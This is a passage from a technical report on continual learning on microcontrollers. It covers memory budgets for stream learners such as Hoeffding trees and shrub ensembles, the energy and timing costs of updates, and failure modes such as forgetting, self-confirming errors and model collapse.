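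Some systems shrink the samples instead. The survey by Pavan and colleagues includes one that stores them as binary codes. With one bit per feature, 500 samples would take 4 kB instead of 128 kB, but the features would be much coarser. Another system fills its buffer with a few synthetic samples that condense a larger set.

Methods that need no old data also use extra memory. Elastic weight consolidation, for example, protects old knowledge by storing each weight's earlier value and a measure of its importance. If the device trained all layers of the example network, these numbers would take 164 kB. Recursive least squares needs less memory when only the classifier learns, because its matrix takes 16 kB, the space of 64 stored samples.

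Every item in the table stays the same size while the device runs, and so does a nearest-neighbour store with a fixed limit. Decision trees are harder to keep within a limit because they learn by adding nodes.

### Seven learners under a memory limit

In August 2026, Buschjäger and colleagues tested how much memory seven stream learners use over long streams. Four of them appeared earlier: the ordinary Hoeffding tree, the adaptive Hoeffding tree, the Extremely Fast Decision Tree and the adaptive random forest. The other three were:

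- **Streaming Random Patches**, an ensemble in which each tree works with its own random subset of the features
- **PLASTIC**, a single tree that can restructure itself and aims to stay compact
- **Shrub ensembles**, which hold a limited number of small trees and replace the least useful ones

The tests used 13 streams. Six were artificial, with 10 million samples each. The other seven contained real data and ranged from about 14,000 samples, in a 36-month gas sensor record, to 11 million. The memory budgets ranged from 128 KiB (131 kB) to 8 MiB and covered only the learner. For each budget, the researchers tried up to 20 random settings per method and repeated each three times. They also ran every method without a memory limit.

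Of the 6,463 experiments, 354 failed. All the failures involved adaptive random forests or Streaming Random Patches, partly because these ensembles needed more memory at the start than the budget allowed.

### Too large at the start, or too large later

The table shows how the learners changed over a stream when they had no memory limit. Growth is the final size divided by the size after 10% of the stream. Slowdown compares the time per sample in the last 10% of the stream with the time per sample between 2% and 10% of the way through.

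| Learner | Median growth | Median slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | 7.37 times | 1.42 times |
| Extremely Fast Decision Tree | 5.87 times | 1.16 times |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 1.59 times | About none |
| Streaming Random Patches | 1.05 times | About none |
| Adaptive random forest | 1.04 times | About none |
| PLASTIC | None | About none |
| Shrub ensembles | None | About none |

The two large ensembles hardly grew, but they started out so big that their most accurate versions exceeded the 128 KiB budget almost immediately on nearly every stream. This is plausible given the earlier example with 64 features and six classes, where each leaf of a Hoeffding tree takes 3.1 kB. At that size, an ensemble of 15 trees, the smallest tested, would exceed 128 KiB once each tree had three leaves, even without counting the change detectors.

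Single trees, by contrast, fitted at first but outgrew the memory budget later. In the same example, a tree with ten leaves takes 31 kB. If it grew by the median factor of 7.37, it would need 226 kB, which is more than the 256 kB board has left after the firmware and the feature extractor.

How soon this happens depends on how often the device receives labels. To reach 10 million samples in ten years, it would need one label every 32 seconds, which few devices will receive. But the Hoeffding tree at least doubled in size on all 13 streams, including the gas record, and a device receiving 50 labelled samples a day would reach the length of that record in only nine months.

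With larger memory budgets, methods took longer to exceed the limit. At 512 KiB, every method except PLASTIC and shrub ensembles still exceeded it on some streams. At 2 MiB, most runs finished within the limit, although the adaptive Hoeffding tree, the Extremely Fast Decision Tree and the adaptive random forest still had difficulty doing so.

The slowdown was much smaller than the growth, probably because each sample follows a single path through the tree, and a balanced tree with seven times as many leaves is only about three comparisons deeper. The adaptive Hoeffding tree and PLASTIC slowed down noticeably on a few streams, and Buschjäger and colleagues suspect that restructuring is the cause.

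The number of nodes can be a misleading measure of memory. In the forests that Assis and colleagues tested, ordinary Hoeffding trees averaged 684 nodes and Extremely Fast Decision Trees averaged 344. However, an ordinary tree keeps statistics only at its leaves, which make up about 342 of the 684 nodes if every split has two branches. The Extremely Fast Decision Tree keeps statistics at all 344 nodes, so the two need about the same memory.

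### Accuracy at each budget

Buschjäger and colleagues ranked the methods by accuracy, counting only runs that never exceeded the budget. They gave a method an accuracy of zero on any stream where it had no such run.

| Budget | Methods with the best average ranks |
|---|---|
| 128 KiB | PLASTIC and shrub ensembles |
| Other budgets below 1 MiB | Shrub ensembles, Hoeffding tree and Extremely Fast Decision Tree |
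| Larger budgets | Adaptive random forest and Streaming Random Patches, then shrub ensembles |

The ensembles that are usually most accurate in server comparisons therefore need megabytes of memory to outperform other methods. The example board has 173 kB left after the firmware and the feature extractor, so only the smallest budget in the benchmark applies. Only PLASTIC and shrub ensembles stayed within that budget on all 13 streams.

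### Model size around known drifts

Two of the artificial streams contain loan applications, and the rule for approving them changes 39 times, once every 250,000 samples, abruptly in one stream and gradually in the other. The Hoeffding tree kept growing and became steadily slower. The adaptive Hoeffding tree repeatedly shrank and grew back, often near a rule change. The adaptive random forest fluctuated around a fairly stable size because it replaced individual trees, and the shrub ensemble stayed small throughout.

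The device needs enough RAM for the largest size the tree reaches between two contractions, plus room for any replacement branch that grows while the old one is still in use. Because the tree shrinks and regrows, its average size would understate the memory needed.

### How far the benchmark applies to microcontrollers

The experiments ran on server processors, since no common software runs all these learners on small chips. The memory sizes are also not fully comparable, because they were measured in different ways. Six of the learners are Java programs, and the test software measured their size by tracing every object in memory. The shrub ensembles are written in C++, and their code adds up the size of its own data structures. Java adds overhead to each object, so a compact rewrite of the forests might need less memory than the results suggest.

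The growth factors are more reliable because they compare each learner with itself. PLASTIC is also one of the Java programs, so the difference in counting cannot explain why it fits in 128 KiB.

The accuracy results are best cases because Buschjäger and colleagues chose the settings for each stream and budget after seeing the results of every run. Engineers have to choose them before deployment. Buschjäger also helped develop shrub ensembles, the only method near the top at every budget, so an independent comparison would be useful.

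### Slowing the growth of a single tree

One way to save memory is to make a tree split less often. Lourenço, Rodrigo and colleagues (2025), in *DFDT*, combined four mechanisms for this:

- **An adaptive tie threshold.** When two features are about equally good, the tree splits once the Hoeffding margin falls below its own past average. This makes the tree grow faster.
- **An adaptive waiting period.** After a failed attempt to split, the tree calculates how many more samples it needs and waits for them.
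- **Stricter split rules.** A leaf can split only if it has received enough samples, and if its mix of classes and the expected gain compare well with those at earlier splits.
- **Leaf deactivation.** A leaf that receives less than a fifth of the average number of samples per leaf stops splitting.

The table shows accuracy on the two largest datasets in the comparison as the mechanisms are added one at a time. The memory score is an average over the larger datasets, and a higher score means less memory use.

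| Version | Forest types | Poker hands | Memory score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Hoeffding tree | 79.5% | 74.2% | 0.92 |
| With adaptive tie threshold | 88.7% | 93.0% | 0.00 |
| And adaptive waiting period | 85.3% | 92.5% | 0.47 |
| And stricter split rules | 80.1% | 84.7% | 0.91 |
| And leaf deactivation | 70.9% | 72.9% | 0.94 |

The version with stricter rules used about as much memory as the ordinary tree and was more accurate on both datasets. Leaf deactivation saved little more memory and lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points. It may also be risky under drift. In a tree with ten leaves, a leaf stops splitting if it receives less than 2% of the samples, but a gas that is rare one month may be common the next.

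None of these mechanisms sets a hard limit. They slow growth, and a long enough stream can still fill the memory.

Pruning removes branches that already exist. *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams* (2025) describes methods that check whether each branch still fits current data and rebuild it if it doesn't. This suits drift because the branches that waste memory are often the outdated ones. The survey also notes that new nodes can only refine the region their parent covers, so an unpruned tree becomes both larger and less able to adapt.

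### Sharing a fixed amount of memory

Under a hard memory limit, having more trees means making each one smaller. With 3.1 kB per leaf, 128 KiB holds one Hoeffding tree with 42 leaves or 15 trees with fewer than three leaves each. *Dynamic Ensemble Size Adjustment for Memory Constrained Mondrian Forest* (2022) studied this tradeoff for Mondrian forests, whose trees split at random positions. A few deep trees tended to fit noise in the data, while many shallow ones missed real patterns. The best number of trees depended on the memory limit and the data, so the paper proposed adjusting it during the stream.

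In *Mondrian Forest for Data Stream Classification Under Memory Constraints*, Khannouz and Glatard (2022) compared five strategies for handling new samples once a forest has filled its memory. Extending existing nodes to cover the new data, instead of adding nodes, worked best in all their tests. For streams with drift, they also trimmed nodes to make room for new ones. The 2026 benchmark did not include Mondrian forests, so it is unknown how they compare with PLASTIC or shrub ensembles at 128 KiB.

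Training only some of a device's models saves computation but not memory. The system in *Lift What You Can* (Köbschall, Buschjäger and colleagues, 2025) keeps a fixed pool of models with different settings and trains only some of them on each sample, preferring models that use few resources and are almost as accurate as the best. All the models stay in memory, and each one still has to predict every sample so that the system can compare them.

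### Replacing old trees with new ones

Buschjäger, Hess and Morik (2021), in *Shrub Ensembles for Online Classification*, obtained a hard limit by training small trees and making them compete. The device keeps a window of the last B samples and at most M trees, each with a weight in the vote. For each new sample:

1. Add the sample to the window and remove the oldest one.
2. Train a new tree on the window and give it a weight of zero.
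3. Adjust all M + 1 weights by one step of gradient descent.
4. Keep at most the M largest weights, rescale them to add up to 1, and delete every tree whose weight is zero.

A tree that separates B samples perfectly needs at most B leaves and 2B − 1 nodes in total. The system therefore holds at most B samples and M + 1 trees of that size, however long the stream is.

A fixed memory limit can still be too high for a given board. With 64 features and eight bytes per node, a window of 32 samples and 15 trees takes at most 16 kB, while a window of 256 samples and 100 trees can take 478 kB. Both settings are within the ranges of the 2026 benchmark. To keep memory bounded, the device has to train an entire tree for every sample.

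In the 2021 tests, shrub ensembles had the best balance of accuracy and memory on 7 of 12 datasets. On the gas record, they used at most about a tenth as much memory as the other methods. Ensembles of Hoeffding trees kept growing on an artificial stream and reached up to 100 MB. In the 2026 benchmark, median growth over 13 streams was almost zero, but this excludes growth during the first 10% and does not rule out large growth on a particular stream.

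The change detectors in these ensembles also use memory. Adaptive random forests and Streaming Random Patches use ADWIN, whose window grows while the data are stable. Background trees add to peak memory use. Assis and colleagues tested ARTE, an ensemble that simply resets a tree when its detector signals drift. ARTE generally had a lower peak than the adaptive random forest, but a reset tree has to learn the new conditions from scratch.

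### A learning loop that checks its memory

Buschjäger and colleagues propose making the memory limit part of the test-then-train loop. The engineer first sets a budget, and the device then does the following for each sample:

1. Predict the class, compare it with the label and report the result.
2. Measure and report the learner's current memory use.
3. If it exceeds the budget, report a failure and shrink the learner, for example by pruning.
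4. Otherwise, train on the sample.

As of July 2026, the three main libraries for stream learning, MOA, CapyMOA and River, let engineers set a memory limit for some learners, but none has a common way to measure every learner's size or to report when a learner exceeds its limit. None of the three runs on microcontrollers.

The loop checks memory before training, so an update can still push the learner over the budget until the next check. This is harmless on a server, but on a microcontroller the update may fail for lack of free RAM. The budget therefore has to leave room for the largest single update. In the example with 64 features, splitting one leaf into two adds 3.1 kB. In a forest of 15 trees, an abrupt drift could trigger every warning detector at once, and the 15 new background trees would add 46 kB.

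## What does updating cost in time and energy?

An update that fits into RAM can still take too long or drain the battery too quickly. The time and energy spent on updating depend on what the device computes, how efficiently the chip computes it, and how often. They can also increase with use, as with the Hoeffding trees that slowed down as they grew.

### From operations to millijoules

Two formulas turn a count of operations into time and energy:

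time = operations × clock cycles per operation / clock speed

energy = power × time

Suppose a Cortex-M4 runs the convolutional network from the earlier example at 64 MHz, draws 30 mW, and takes four clock cycles per multiplication, including loading the numbers from memory. Metal-oxide gas sensors need heating, so for the table, suppose also that one sensor draws 20 mW for 10 seconds per reading.

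| Step | Multiplications | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing, one heated sensor | – | 10 s | 200 mJ |
| Feature extraction | 980,000 | 61 ms | 1.8 mJ |
| Prediction by the linear classifier | 384 | 0.02 ms | 0.0007 mJ |
| Update of the classifier, gradient descent | 390 | 0.02 ms | 0.0007 mJ |
| Update of the classifier, recursive least squares | 12,800 | 0.8 ms | 0.02 mJ |
| Update of all layers | 1.8 million | 113 ms | 3.4 mJ |

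Updating only the classifier takes almost no time or energy compared with computing the features. Sensing takes far more than either step. An array of 16 such sensors would use 3.2 J per reading, over 900 times the energy needed to update every layer.

The backward pass needs about twice as many multiplications as the forward pass, but it can use far more than twice the energy. Schubert, Kasper and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Time Optimization of Deep Neural Networks for Intermittent Learning on Microcontrollers*, measured individual layers on an nRF52840, a Cortex-M4 chip. Dividing their average absolute errors by their relative errors gives an average energy per convolutional layer of about 0.16 mJ forward and 2.2 mJ backward, a factor of 14. For fully connected layers the factor is about seven. A likely reason is that the forward pass uses optimised 8-bit arithmetic, while training adds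 floating-point steps and extra memory writes. With a factor of 14, updating all layers of the example network would take about 25 mJ instead of 3.4 mJ.

Number formats can also affect energy use less than expected. In a test on an STM32H7 chip, *16-bit Precision of Convolutional Neural Networks on Microcontroller Units for 8-bit Costs* (2026) reports 1.95 mJ per prediction with 16-bit numbers and 1.80 mJ with 8-bit numbers, a saving of only 8%.

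### Measured updates on one footing

Such estimates are rough, so measurements matter. *Energy Measurement and Optimization of TinyML in Resource-Constrained Embedded Systems* (2026), a survey, found twelve studies that measured current, voltage or power directly on the device. Most work of this kind measures the energy of prediction, and few papers report the energy of an update.

FORGE on an ESP32-S3 and the clustering system from Cork on an STM32H7, both described earlier, can be compared. The last column shows how many images each could process, including adaptation, on a 1,000 mAh battery at 3.7 V, which holds about 13,300 J.

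| System | Prediction by the network | Added by adaptation | Images per battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | 286 ms, 122 mJ | 22 ms, 8 mJ | 102,000 |
| Cork, 2 features | 442 ms, 499 mJ | 123 ms, 113 mJ | 22,000 |
| Cork, 1,280 features | 442 ms, 499 mJ | 199 ms, 189 mJ | 19,000 |

Adaptation adds 7% to the energy of a prediction in FORGE and 23 to 38% in the Cork system, where the added energy also covers assigning the image to a cluster. In all three cases, running the network uses most of the energy, so a smaller network would extend battery life more than a more efficient update rule would.

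The boards and networks differ, and the researchers may also have used different measurement methods. The Cork figures imply about 1.1 W, nearly twice the highest datasheet estimate for a Cortex-M7 in the earlier hardware table, so they probably include other parts of the board. *Measure the Deployment, Not Just the Model* (2026) measures the whole development board because the battery has to supply every component. Other researchers subtract the idle power to isolate the energy used by the computation. That makes algorithms easier to compare but understates the energy the battery has to supply.

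Training a network from scratch takes far more time and energy than updating one. *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* describes a network with 20,595 weights, about as many as the example network. One nine-minute training run on an ESP32-S3 used about 0.07 Wh, or 250 J. The same battery would last for about 53 runs.

In their survey, Pavan and colleagues found no work on continuing drift that reports energy use. This is a serious gap because a device that updates for years uses energy on every update. Three of the six works on continuing drift report time, but one gives it per sample, one per batch and one for a complete run.

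Of the roughly 70 works in the survey, 17 report energy use. Nine give the total for a training run. Of the other eight, two report energy per sample, two per batch, two per pass through the data and two per learning event. Readers cannot convert between these units without knowing how many samples a run contains. Pavan and colleagues propose a benchmark that runs the same learners on different chips and reports the energy of a clearly defined learning event.

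### How long a battery lasts

Suppose each update takes 0.7 J, about what the larger Cork system uses for one image, including the prediction. A battery with 13,300 J then lasts for 19,000 updates. One update a minute would drain it in 13 days. At one an hour, the updates alone would take more than two years.

For a small classifier, by contrast, an update that takes 10 ms at 50 mW uses 0.5 mJ, so the same battery could supply 26 million of them. One update a minute would use 0.72 J a day and take about 50 years to empty the battery, though other drains would empty it long before then.

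The largest of these is often the power the board draws while idle. In 2024, Deutel and colleagues measured the idle current of three boards. The table converts their figures to power, assuming a 3.3 V supply, and shows how long the battery would last if the board stayed idle.

| Chip | Idle current | Idle power | Battery life when idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2040, Cortex-M0+ | 31 mA | 103 mW | 1.5 days |
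| nRF52840, Cortex-M4 | 7 mA | 24 mW | 6.4 days |
| IMXRT2062, Cortex-M7 | 108 mA | 357 mW | 10 hours |

Excluding idle power, the Cortex-M7 used the least energy per training sample. It is the best choice only if samples arrive so fast that it is rarely idle. When samples arrive slowly, the nRF52840 usually uses the least energy overall, although it was the least efficient per training sample.

A battery-powered device therefore has to sleep between readings. Sleeping for a day at an assumed 0.03 mW uses 2.6 J, while idling for a day on the nRF52840 uses about 2,100 J. Waking up also uses energy, because the clock and memory must settle before work starts. If this takes 2 ms at 30 mW, it uses 0.06 mJ, more than 80 times the energy of a gradient step on the example classifier.

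A device can save most of this time and energy by updating while it is already awake for a prediction. If labels arrive later, it can store them and process them at the next reading. When drift is slow, a delay of one reading makes almost no difference to accuracy.

### Saving weights to flash

To keep updated weights through a power failure, the device must copy them from RAM to permanent memory, which on most microcontrollers is flash.

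Flash wears out because the device has to erase a whole page before rewriting it, and each page tolerates a limited number of erasures. Suppose the limit is 10,000, a common rating, and a page holds 4 kB. The example classifier takes 1.6 kB. If the device updates the classifier once a minute and saves it to the same page each time, the page reaches its limit in seven days. Spreading the copies over ten pages, with two copies in each, extends this to 139 days. Saving once a day to a single page extends it to 27 years.

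Saving can also take more energy than learning. If erasing a page takes 100 ms at 20 mW, saving one page uses 2 mJ, four times the 0.5 mJ used by the update. Saving all the weights of the example network takes 21 pages and about 42 mJ.

When drift is slow, saving the weights infrequently is a reasonable compromise. If ageing raises the gas sensor's readings by 0.025 units a day, a power failure that erases a day of learning leaves the class means about 0.025 units further behind, which is small compared with the error of about 0.1 units that chance variation causes even at the best step size. After an abrupt change, such as a sensor replacement, the device should save the new weights as soon as it has adapted.

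### Learning on interrupted power

A solar-powered device may lose power in the middle of an update. Schubert and colleagues address this by placing checkpoints between the layers of a network, in both the forward and the backward pass:

1. Run one layer.
2. If the stored energy is about to run out, copy the current state to permanent memory.
3. Wait until the energy store has recharged.
4. Restore the state and continue with the next layer.

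An update can then extend over several charges, as long as no single layer needs more energy than the store holds. With a 5 mJ store, a network that needs 8 mJ in total, including 6 mJ for one layer, can never finish an update. A network that needs 10 mJ in total but at most 3 mJ per layer can finish.

Schubert and colleagues store the checkpoints in ferroelectric RAM (FRAM), which keeps its contents without power, needs no erasing and withstands far more writes than flash. They measured transfers of 10 to 300 kB and found that energy rises almost exactly in proportion to size. Their error figures imply about 17 mJ for an average transfer, or roughly 0.11 mJ per kilobyte if the sizes were evenly spread.

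At that rate, saving the example classifier would take about 0.2 mJ. Saving the 16 kB output of the network's second convolutional layer would take 1.8 mJ, as much as the estimate for the whole forward pass, and reading it back takes about the same. Frequent interruptions can therefore make saving and restoring use more energy than the learning itself.

Engineers can estimate in advance whether the energy store can power each layer. The paper predicts a layer's energy use from its number of operations and the amount of data it moves, with a weighted average error of 16.6%. But the predictions tend to be too low for backward passes, so a device that trains needs a generous safety margin.

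### When updates delay predictions

Updates can also reduce accuracy by keeping the processor busy when the next input arrives. Standard tests of test-time adaptation hide this, because the data stream waits until each update has finished. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, tested 11 adaptation methods in more than 750 timed evaluations with three kinds of limit:

- Inputs arrive at a fixed rate, and the device loses those it cannot process in time.
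- A user waits for each answer, which loses value the later it comes.
- The device has a fixed total time for adaptation and must then continue with the model it has.

The main experiments used ResNet-50, a standard image network, on a desktop graphics processor. They tested nine methods on 15 kinds of image corruption under 16 time limits, giving 240 combinations of corruption and time limit. Without time limits, a method called CMF had the highest average accuracy, 49.1%, and was the best on ten of the 15 corruptions. Under time limits, at least one other method did better than CMF in 211 of the 240 cases, and CMF did worse than the network without adaptation in 79.

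Of CMF's 211 losses, 80 would have occurred even without time limits, because another method was already more accurate on five of the 15 corruptions. Time limits account for the other 131, so ordinary accuracy rankings are a poor guide when time is short. ETA won most often, in 103 cases, although it was never the best without time limits.

When inputs arrive at a fixed rate and a lost input counts as an error, updating helps only if

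share of inputs served × accuracy on served inputs > accuracy of the fixed model

To classify more inputs correctly than the fixed model, an updated model needs an accuracy on the inputs it serves that exceeds the fixed model's accuracy divided by the share served. If updating halves that share, the updated model must be more than twice as accurate. It would then need more than 60% accuracy to beat a fixed model that is 30% accurate, and it could not beat one that is at least 50% accurate.

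In the earlier comparison on the 36-month gas record, a fixed classifier averaged 39% accuracy and one trained with a few new labels per batch averaged 81%. If updating had halved the share of readings the second classifier served, it would have needed more than 78% accuracy on those readings to beat the fixed one overall, so nearly all of the gain would have disappeared.

The table shows results when batches of 64 images arrive about as fast as the unadapted network can process them. AdaBN only re-estimates normalisation statistics, while the methods below it also use backpropagation.

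| Method | Share served | Accuracy on served images | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| AdaBN | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| ETA | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| TENT | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| CMF | 25.1% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

AdaBN performed best because it added only about 1 ms to each batch, while the backpropagation methods added 56 to 154 ms after the prediction. A buffer with space for one waiting batch also helped. Without it, AdaBN would have finished just too late for every second batch and served only 50% of the batches. For the gas sensor with 128 readings per sample, such a buffer takes 512 bytes.

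Slow hardware makes the delays worse. On a Raspberry Pi 5 with a smaller network, one TENT update took 1.3 seconds, while a prediction took 0.5 seconds. At full load, TENT served 30% of the batches and its overall accuracy was 24%, compared with 61% without adaptation and 77% with AdaBN. When batches arrived at a quarter of that rate, TENT had enough time and reached 80% accuracy.

The study did not include microcontrollers, but the same condition applies to them. It matters little for a gas sensor that takes one reading a minute, since even updating all layers of the example network takes a fraction of a second. Continuous audio leaves less time, although the slowest board in Disabato and Roveri's tests needed only about 0.2 seconds for each second of sound. When time is short, a device can put predictions first and skip the update if another input is waiting.

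When the total time for adaptation was limited to one second, most of the backpropagation methods could adapt to only 7 to 18 of 781 batches before the model had to stay fixed. All but one then fell to 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, because they had discarded the network's original normalisation statistics and had not processed enough data to replace them. When Sreeram and colleagues kept the original statistics in ETA, its overall accuracy on images with altered brightness rose from 1.6% to 66.5%. A device that stops updating to save its battery faces the same risk, so it should keep the original statistics in flash until the new ones are reliable.

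## What makes a continuously updated model unstable without an attacker?

An update can fit into RAM, finish on time and use little energy, and still make the model worse. Each update starts from the model the previous one produced, so a mistake stays in the weights until something corrects it. Many of the resulting failures build up slowly from ordinary data.

### When a season or a user returns

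Constant forgetting lets a model track drift, but it also erases what the model learned about conditions that will return. With a step size of 0.016, a reading's weight in a running mean falls to about a ten-millionth of its initial value after 1,000 further readings. If humid summer air raises a gas sensor's readings by 0.5 units, the class means start the next summer 0.5 units too low and again need about 130 readings of each gas to close nearly 90% of the gap.

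A simple classifier therefore loses a few days. A neural network can lose much more, because all classes and users share its features. In *Gated Adaptation for Continual Learning in Human Activity Recognition*, a small network learned to recognise the activities of one person after another. Catastrophic forgetting reduced its accuracy on the first person from 85% to 40% after it had trained on three more people.

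The table shows results for a larger network with 7.4 million weights, trained on eight people in turn. Forgetting is the drop from the best to the final accuracy on each person, averaged over all eight. The memory figures for elastic weight consolidation and the gates are estimates that assume four bytes per number.

| Method | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train all layers | 56.7% | 39.7 points | None |
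| Train all layers with elastic weight consolidation | 66.2% | 29.8 points | 60 MB |
| Freeze the feature extractor, train the classifier | 76.5% | 17.5 points | None |
| Freeze the feature extractor, train gates and the classifier | 77.7% | 16.2 points | 0.8 MB |
| Train all layers with replay of 500 samples | 90.1% | 6.3 points | 10.3 MB |

A gate multiplies one channel of features by a number between 0 and 1, so it can weaken a feature but not rewrite it. Freezing the extractor lowers accuracy on new data only slightly. Right after the model trained on a new person, its accuracy on that person was 93.9% with the extractor frozen, compared with 96.5% when all layers learned. Freezing is also the only one of these protections that takes no extra memory. Replay protects old knowledge best, but its buffer alone is far larger than the RAM of any Cortex-M device in the earlier table.

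Elastic weight consolidation, which holds important weights near their old values, is less dependable than replay. In *Cross-User Adaptation for sEMG Gesture Recognition via Continual Learning* (2026), networks learned to recognize hand gestures from muscle signals. Forgetting was 1.8 to 5.8 points with replay. With elastic weight consolidation it was 16.2 to 28.5 points, about the same as with no protection.

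Drift seems to cause less forgetting than a sequence of separate tasks. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) measured this for PatchCore, which detects faulty products and replays old samples. On two sets of separate tasks, its score on earlier tasks fell by 0.023 and 0.038 (a perfect score is 1). Under simulated colour and blur drift, its score on earlier data rose by 0.043 and 0.022. The drift tests used a different dataset, which may explain part of the difference.

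If the same few conditions keep returning, a device can store a classifier for each. The six-gas classifier takes 1.6 kB, so four seasonal copies fit easily into flash. The device must still choose between them, for example by date or by comparing their errors on the latest labelled samples. Ageing continues between seasons, so a stored copy is a better starting point but still needs updating.

### Long runs of one class

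If a factory uses only ethanol for weeks, gradient descent keeps changing the classifier even when every prediction is right, because no prediction is completely certain. Each update makes ethanol slightly more probable for all inputs.

Suppose the sensor reads about 10 units in ethanol and 14 in acetone, and the classifier starts with correct probabilities and a boundary at 12. Only its two offsets learn, with a step size of 0.1. After about 500 correctly labelled ethanol readings in a row, the boundary has moved to 12.5, and the device would mistake 6.7% of acetone readings for ethanol instead of 2.3%. After about 2,200, the boundary is at 13 and the device would mistake 16%. Once acetone returns, about 80 labelled readings bring the boundary back to 12.5. But the device is most likely to miss acetone when it first appears, which may be when accuracy matters most.

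Class prototypes avoid this problem as long as the labels are correct, because an ethanol reading does not move the acetone prototype. For other classifiers, replaying stored samples can restore the balance. Storing 20 samples for each of six gases takes 31 kB. If each update also uses one stored sample of each of the other five gases, it takes six times as many multiplications, which is still few for a linear classifier. The replayed samples must be balanced by class, because drawing uniformly from the buffer can introduce bias when the stream is unbalanced, as Chathoth (2026) warns in *Contrastive Continual Learning for Model Adaptability in Internet of Things*.

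The harm from a run of same-class inputs depends on the number of classes and the length of the run. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tested image networks on 1,000 classes, with the images in random order and then with similar labels close together. The order changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for every method. A device that is exposed to a single gas for a month faces a much more extreme imbalance.

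### Errors that confirm themselves

Long runs of a single gas are more dangerous when the device learns from its own predictions. Suppose it keeps a running mean for each gas, labels each reading as the gas with the nearer mean, and updates that mean with a step size of 0.016. Only ethanol is present, and the sensor does not age. At first, 2.3% of ethanol readings exceed the boundary of 12 units, so the device labels them as acetone. These readings average about 12.4 units and pull the acetone mean down from 14. This lowers the boundary, so the device mislabels more ethanol.

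| Ethanol readings so far (approximate) | Acetone mean | Share of ethanol labelled as acetone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 13 | 8% |
| 1,600 | 12 | 21% |
| 2,300 | 11 | 44% |
| Final state | 10.8 | 50% |

Eventually the two means split the ethanol readings between them, and the device can no longer recognize acetone. At 50 readings a day, most of this change takes about six weeks.

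Skipping unreliable samples slows the process. If the device ignores readings more than 1.5 units from the nearer mean, the acetone mean still falls, but about five times more slowly at first.

Anchoring can stop this. If the device also moves both means 0.2% of the way back to their original values after each reading, the acetone mean settles at about 13.5, and the device mislabels only about 4% of ethanol readings. Anchoring requires storing two extra numbers, and it also keeps the means from fully adjusting when the sensor really ages. If both gases are present equally often and ageing shifts the readings by 3 units, the means would lag by about 0.65 units, and the error rate would be 4.6% instead of 2.3%.

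Neural networks can be biased towards certain classes from the start. Danilowski and colleagues found that a network trained on clean images classified a disproportionate share of noisy ones as frogs. Adding data can also reduce accuracy. When they doubled the number of unlabelled images from 4,096 to 8,192, the accuracy of SHOT on a vision transformer fell from 80% to 72%, and they did not identify the cause.

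### Collapse and resets

Over a long stream, such errors can lead to model collapse, in which a network assigns nearly all inputs to a few classes. Lim and colleagues studied this on a stream of images whose corruption gradually changes from one type to another. The table gives the accuracy of a vision transformer on the easiest and hardest versions of this stream. ETA trains the network to make more confident predictions on unlabelled images, and skips images on which the network is too uncertain.

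| Method | Easy stream | Hard stream |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.9% | 14.8% |
| ETA | 45.1% | 1.2% |
| ETA with a full reset at fixed intervals | 60.0% | 23.3% |
| ETA with selective resets | 60.6% | 24.5% |

Skipping unreliable images was therefore not enough, and on both streams adapting without resets was worse than not adapting. On a second network, ResNet-50, anchoring the model with a penalty for changing important weights raised ETA's accuracy from 19% to 39% on a stream of medium difficulty. On the hard stream, accuracy stayed below 1% with or without the penalty.

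A full reset restores all the original weights, which also discards what the network has usefully learned. The selective version works without labels:

1. Average the network's scores over a batch and turn them into class probabilities p_c.
2. Calculate the concentration C = Σ p_c log p_c. This is the entropy with its sign reversed, so it rises as the predictions concentrate on fewer classes.
3. If C is above its own running average, reset the last layers of the network. The further above the average it is, the more layers are reset.

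The order matters because the damage from wrong labels starts near the output. Selective resets were only slightly better than fixed ones in the table, but with ResNet-50 and ETA on the hard stream, they reached 17.1% accuracy, compared with 9.8% for fixed resets.

A month of pure ethanol also raises C, so the device cannot distinguish it from collapse. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets improved accuracy in their tests. This may not hold for an ageing sensor, because after 3 units of ageing, a reset to the factory model would bring back an error rate of 42%. A device with an ageing sensor should instead reset to a recent model that has passed a test.

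Resetting the model uses few resources on a microcontroller, because the original weights can stay in flash and the device only has to copy them. The full method of Lim and colleagues needs more memory. For each trainable weight, it stores an average value and an importance value for the time since the last reset, and another pair for earlier periods. These four numbers per weight would take 328 kB if all layers of the example convolutional network learned, but 6.2 kB if only the classifier did.

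Continuously updated models do not always collapse. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) ran three methods, including TENT, through 256 batches of corrupted images without a reset and found no collapse. Their test was short compared with that of Lim and colleagues, which ran for about 110,000 batches.

The same study shows a milder failure. Across 75 combinations of corruption type and severity, TENT raised accuracy by an average of 13.3 percentage points, but each of the three methods did worse than the fixed network in six or seven cases. Most of these were mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the fixed network was already at least 90% accurate and adapting had little room to improve it.

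Updating too cautiously can also remove the benefit of learning. One of the methods, EATA, skipped images whose prediction entropy exceeded 0.4 times the maximum. In a two-gas classifier, this rule would exclude every reading for which the more likely gas had a predicted probability below about 92%. EATA's accuracy differed by an average of only 0.09 points from re-estimating the normalisation statistics alone, so its gradient updates had almost no effect on average accuracy. The entropy rule may not be the only reason, because EATA also skipped repetitive images and strongly penalised changes to important weights.

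### Losing the ability to learn

After long training, a neural network may become unable to learn new data, even if they are no harder than before. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. In one mechanism, a filter's output becomes negative for every input, so ReLU always turns it into zero. The gradient is then zero too, and the filter never changes again. *FIRE* (2026) lists other signs, including growing weights and features that become copies or combinations of one another. According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause remains unknown.

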